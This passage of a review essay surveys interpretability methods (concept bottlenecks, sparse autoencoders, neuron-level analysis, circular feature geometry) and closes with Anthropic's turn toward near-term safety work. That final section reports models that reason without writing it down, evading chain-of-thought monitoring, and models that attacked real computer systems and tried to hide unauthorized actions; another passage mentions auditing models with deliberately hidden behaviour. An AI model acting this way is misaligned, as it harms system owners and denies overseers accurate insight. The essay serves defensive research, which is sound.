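where S is the variance of the part of the sum that the listed concepts can predict and N is the variance of the rest. Suppose the sum is k + u, where k is listed and has variance 1, and u is missing and has variance 1 of its own. If u is otherwise unrelated to k, the best accuracy is 75%. It rises to 81% if u also increases by half a unit for every unit of k, and falls to 65% if u decreases by that much. A missing concept that opposes the listed ones therefore does the most damage.

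Simulations on 600 artificial datasets were consistent with this. Bottleneck models were less accurate when the missing concept was frustrating than when it reinforced the listed concepts, while ordinary classifiers were about equally accurate in both cases. The measure was also higher in the frustrated datasets, but a version with plain cosines did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of dataset.

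However, the measure should not have worked on these datasets. If g points the same way for every activation, the similarity of u and v is the sign of g · u times the sign of g · v. An autoencoder direction's sign then appears twice in the product and cancels, so no pair can be frustrated. The best possible classifier for the artificial data has this property because the class depends on a weighted sum. Whatever the measure detected must therefore come from how the fitted classifiers fell short of the best one. This objection does not apply to a simulation of the traveller's world with a curved class boundary, where the measure was also higher on a round Earth than on a flat one.

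The tests on real data involved detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines and classifying photographs of gulls and terns. For sarcasm, the listed concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was the intensity of the sentiment. For the birds, the listed concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing one was a solid wing pattern. Adding the third concept to the bottleneck reduced the frustration between the other two in both tasks (p = 0.0488 for each). The evidence is thin because each comparison rests on ten models with overlapping training data. The researchers also already knew the missing concept, whereas a user would have to work out what an unlabelled autoencoder direction means.

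### New words for machine concepts

Adding a concept to the list works only if people can name it. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that they often can't. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, which makes interpretability partly a problem of communication. They propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. A useful word has to be general enough to apply in many contexts and specific enough to tell the listener something.

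As a demonstration, they added new tokens to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those tokens. One new word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. These experiments show that a model can learn a word for something people want, but they are weaker evidence for the argument's main claim, because people can already name length and variety.

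Evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters by showing them example positions. The grandmasters got better at solving positions of the same kind. But in chess, finding the right move is an objective test of understanding. With a language model, a person could learn to use a new word for a concept consistently and still misunderstand how the model uses that concept.

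### Directions found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts, so it can find a direction that nobody thought to label, and people can name it afterwards. But it is hard to know whether its directions are the right ones. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* points out that small changes in training produce very different sets of directions that rebuild the activations about equally well. Automatic interpretability scores are not enough to identify the right directions either, because random directions can score about as highly.

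The paper therefore uses labelled concepts as a partial check. An autoencoder rebuilds an activation by adding up directions D₁, D₂, … with strengths that are never negative. The set of all vectors it could make in this way is its concept cone:

α₁D₁ + α₂D₂ + …, with every αᵢ ≥ 0.

The cone of (1, 0) and (1, 1), for example, contains their sum, (2, 1), but not (0, 1), which would require subtracting the first direction from the second. The paper's hypothesis is that a good autoencoder's cone contains, at least approximately, the concept directions of a bottleneck model trained on labels. The autoencoder may have many further directions, since nobody expects the labels to cover everything.

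Each labelled concept should need only a few autoencoder directions. Without this condition, even a random autoencoder of the usual size would almost certainly contain every labelled concept. By a theorem James Wendel proved in 1962, the cone of 2d random directions in d dimensions has a one-half chance of covering the entire space, and with many more directions it almost certainly does. Autoencoders often have eight or more times as many directions as dimensions. The paper therefore combines several measures, including how many directions a match requires, and it found that autoencoders came closest to the labelled concepts within a limited range of sparsity.

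Another weakness of the geometric test is that it compares the bottleneck's rows, which are reading directions, with the writing directions that an autoencoder uses to rebuild activations. In the earlier example with h = (s + n, n), the reading direction for s, (1, −1), lies outside the cone of the two writing directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the test would fail even though both methods are right. The frustration measure also compares bottleneck rows with autoencoder directions. Comparing the two methods' scores on real inputs avoids this problem, and the paper also includes measures of that kind.

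Discovered directions can also supply the concepts for a bottleneck model. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from a trained image classifier. A multimodal language model then names the concepts and labels a selection of images, and the bottleneck learns to predict those labels. Concepts taken from the classifier are less likely than those listed in advance to be unhelpful for the task or impossible to learn from the available images.

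To limit leakage, De Santis and colleagues compare models that use the same number of concepts per decision. In this comparison, their models were consistently more accurate than earlier bottlenecks and predicted their concepts better. This is good evidence that discovered concepts are useful for the task, but weaker evidence that they are named correctly, because a model that labels the images can make systematic mistakes, as CLIP and Grounding DINO did.

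Sparse autoencoders have a poor record when people already know what they are looking for. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which a good set of concepts should help most, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differ from the training data. The autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding them to the set of ordinary methods to choose from gave no consistent improvement. In the same year Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that a difference of means detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders, and that prompting the model was better for steering. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also say that supervised methods often outperform learned dictionaries.

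These comparisons favour probes because they begin with a named concept and labels for it. Autoencoders should do better when nobody knows the concept in advance. But if autoencoders recover the network's real units, those units should also make known concepts easier to detect, and the 2025 results count against that.

### The return to neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because neurons seemed hopeless. In a language model, a neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. In many current models it computes

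a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where x is the input to the block, g and u are learned vectors, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is its fixed writing direction. If g · x is 2 and u · x is −3, a is about −5.3, so the neuron subtracts 5.3w.

Rotating the neurons' values, unlike rotating the residual stream, would change what the model computes, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. Training may therefore line up the network's computations with individual neurons.

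The traditional objection to treating single neurons as concepts is that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. A well-known neuron in one image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components gave a more complete and easier to understand explanation of the image classifier AlexNet than its neurons did.

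However, neurons can respond to several things without superposition. The earlier network stored two variables as (0.8p − 0.6q, 0.6p + 0.8q). Both entries respond to both variables, even though there are as many entries as variables and a rotation separates p and q perfectly.

Arora and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had put neurons at a disadvantage by comparing autoencoder features with the entries of the MLP block's output, which are coordinates of the residual stream, instead of with the values of the neurons inside the block. They measured how many units of each kind are needed for Llama 3.1 8B to choose the right verb form, as in "the parents are" versus "the parent is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' scores, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their average values.

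Suppose the difference between the scores is 4 in the original model and 0 when every unit is set to its average. If the difference is 3.6 when all units except the chosen ones are set to their averages, the chosen units reproduce 90% of the effect. If it is 0.4 when only the chosen units are set to their averages, the remaining units account for 10% of the effect. With a perfect set, the first figure would be 100% and the second 0%.

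Using the block's neurons instead of its outputs made the necessary sets about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating effects as well, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, matching autoencoder features. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons corresponded to steps such as identifying the city's state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. Using neurons also avoids a flaw of autoencoders, which always leave part of the activation unexplained. But a small set of units is not necessarily understandable, and subject-verb agreement is a simple task with template sentences.

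In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues much more broadly that the classic evidence for superposition was a mistake. When Cammarata first studied the image classifier InceptionV1, almost no neurons in its last layer were interpretable. After improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Smaller versions used coarser categories rather than packing unrelated things together. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several.

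Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, and another 7% have two related ones. Many of the apparent exceptions grew out of a single job during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation is counted. Training history explains why the "do it yourself" neuron responds to both the letters and the phrase, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably count two jobs.

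In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published Goodfire's detailed measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen blocks to zero raised the model's average prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also traced which earlier units drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

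They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions could predict its behaviour. A judge that saw only the description distinguished text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. Predicting a neuron's effect on the model is a more demanding test than finding a theme in the texts that activate it most. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

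Even 95% accuracy allows many false positives when a neuron rarely fires strongly. If it does so in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time on passages both with and without strong firing, the judge will wrongly flag about 50 passages for every one it flags correctly. The small rise in loss is an average, so errors on rare tokens could still be large. All the sparsity figures come from one model.

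inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. It asks what share of its neurons a model must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the four families of ordinary models, without a router, the share fell as the models grew, but the number of neurons rose:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
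|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The reply also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out a block that processes every token. With that block included, Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all neurons together lowers the necessary share to 12%. These results don't contradict the claim that individual neurons have clear functions, but a person cannot read 286,000 neurons for every token, so explanations would still have to group or select them. Explaining a single behaviour can take far fewer neurons, such as the 200 for verb agreement.

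The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a critic writing as testingthewaters argues that safety work needs explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations. The critic asks for tests on patterns a model must learn from the prompt, on gibberish, and on prompts designed to defeat its safety training. A neuron's description could be accurate on ordinary web text but fail on these inputs.

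### What a neuron contributes

In the Anthropic Fellows study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted neurons by their outputs. They applied the Jacobian lens, which translates a vector into the tokens it tends to make the model produce, to each neuron's writing direction w. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of a Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated jobs when judged by its inputs but only one when judged by its output, since it adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

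Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Getting a model to forget a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

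The 1% figure is the most direct evidence against Turner and colleagues' starting point, but it depends on what the lens can detect. The lens could miss a contribution that does not correspond to any token, such as one that controls where lines break, and so make a neuron look simpler than it is. "John" is also less a concept than a word shared by unrelated things. If many neurons work this way, the network's units may be clear but not the ones people would choose. A concept map with coordinates for "apostle" and "hacking tool" would divide the same computation differently.

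Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons chosen without labels usually detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but less well than classifiers trained on examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model by further training. As with sparse autoencoders, labels give an advantage when the concept is already known, but unsupervised units help find unknown concepts.

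Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both camps may be right about different parts of the model. The residual stream has to carry information between all layers in a limited number of dimensions, so there is a strong reason to compress that information. Compressing it in the neurons too would create interference that is probably not worth correcting. On this view, neurons could be the natural units of computation while the residual stream holds more concepts than it has dimensions.

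Simple algebra connects the two. In models that add MLP outputs to the residual stream without rescaling, a probe with reading direction r gives

r · h = Σ aᵢ(r · wᵢ) + (contributions from attention and the starting vector),

where the sum runs over all neurons so far. Each term shows how much one neuron adds to the score for, say, "true". Neurons can therefore help explain a human-named coordinate even if none of them stands for that concept alone.

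### Circles and other curves

A different objection applies to single neurons, autoencoder directions and labelled probes alike. Joshua Engels and colleagues showed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year too. If Monday is day 0, day d lies at

(cos(360° × d/7), sin(360° × d/7)).

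Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in a circle in their hidden activations. Adding two days means turning by two sevenths of the circle, and moving one day past Sunday leads back to Monday. Engels and colleagues intervened on these circles while the models answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The answers changed as expected from the circular arrangement, which suggests that the models use the circle for this calculation.

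A linear probe for "Tuesday" can still be perfectly accurate. Measuring along Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less than zero for the other days, so a cut-off of 0.8 always separates Tuesday from the rest. But even seven such probes, one for each day, would not show that the model represents the days as positions in a cycle. Steering with the probe's direction also fails, because adding Tuesday's vector to Monday's gives a point halfway between the two days and 1.8 times as far from the centre as any real day.

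The same thing happens with counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, and it represents this count as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Attention then rotates the curve so that the model can compare the count with the line's width.

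A curved representation of counts is more complex than a straight line but more useful. If the counts 1, 2 and 3 lie on a line, no single cut-off can pick out 2, because one of its neighbours is always on the same side. On a curve such as a circle, every point is furthest out in some direction, so a later layer can detect each count with its own cut-off along that direction. Sparse autoencoders split such a curve into many features, each active for a limited range of counts. Viewed separately, these features look like dozens of unrelated concepts, but they all describe one variable. The curve may also explain why the Jacobian lens showed no numbers while a model was breaking lines correctly, since a model can store a count this way without storing it as the token "46".

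Linear maps can still be useful for curved variables. Two linear coordinates are enough to recover a day's position on the circle, and the angle they define gives the day. But most concept maps assume that every concept has its own single direction, and that assumption fails for these variables.

### What would settle the question

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They compare this to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond, because it involved many tests with no correction for their number. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to test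 every explanation against explicit alternatives and measure its uncertainty.

The obvious baselines for units are random directions in the same space and the same units in an untrained network. Tigges and colleagues include random directions among their baselines. Researchers who use a language model to describe neurons from their strongest activations should also have it describe random directions in the same way. If those descriptions predict activations nearly as well as the descriptions of neurons do, the result is due to the language model's skill at describing.

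A direct test of these positions would use one model, one behaviour and a fixed limit on the number of units. Proponents of each position would predict in advance which units matter and what changing them will do, and other people would choose the test inputs. Neurons would do well if they allowed predictions as accurate as those from an autoencoder's units, without using more units. For the circular account of weekdays, the critical test is whether rotating an activation by one seventh of a circle shifts every answer by one day, while adding the "Tuesday" direction does not. Named concepts could give the best predictions for some behaviours but not others, because a network may have learned some of its categories from text in which people use the same ones.

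The existing studies cannot be compared directly because they use different models, tasks and measures of success. The evidence so far favours labelled probes for detecting known concepts, and gives good reason to include neurons in any comparison, which few people did in 2024. Whether neurons are the network's true units, rather than just a convenient set, still depends mostly on how one counts the jobs each neuron does.

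### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's older goal, now a lower priority, was to take models apart into interpretable components and describe how those components produce behaviour. A complete account of this kind has been difficult to produce, while methods that translate activations into text, such as natural language autoencoders, have progressed faster.

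Lindsey's other reasons concern the models themselves. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its output may not reveal.

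A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had similarly shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues describe the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

The errors that matter most depend on how the concept map is used. A monitor for signs of deception needs a coordinate that stays accurate on new inputs, and it can work whether the model computes with neurons, directions or curves. Investigating why a model attacked a real system requires finding what caused the attack, which still depends on interventions and on choosing the right units. Anthropic already uses monitors based on its text-producing tools, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.
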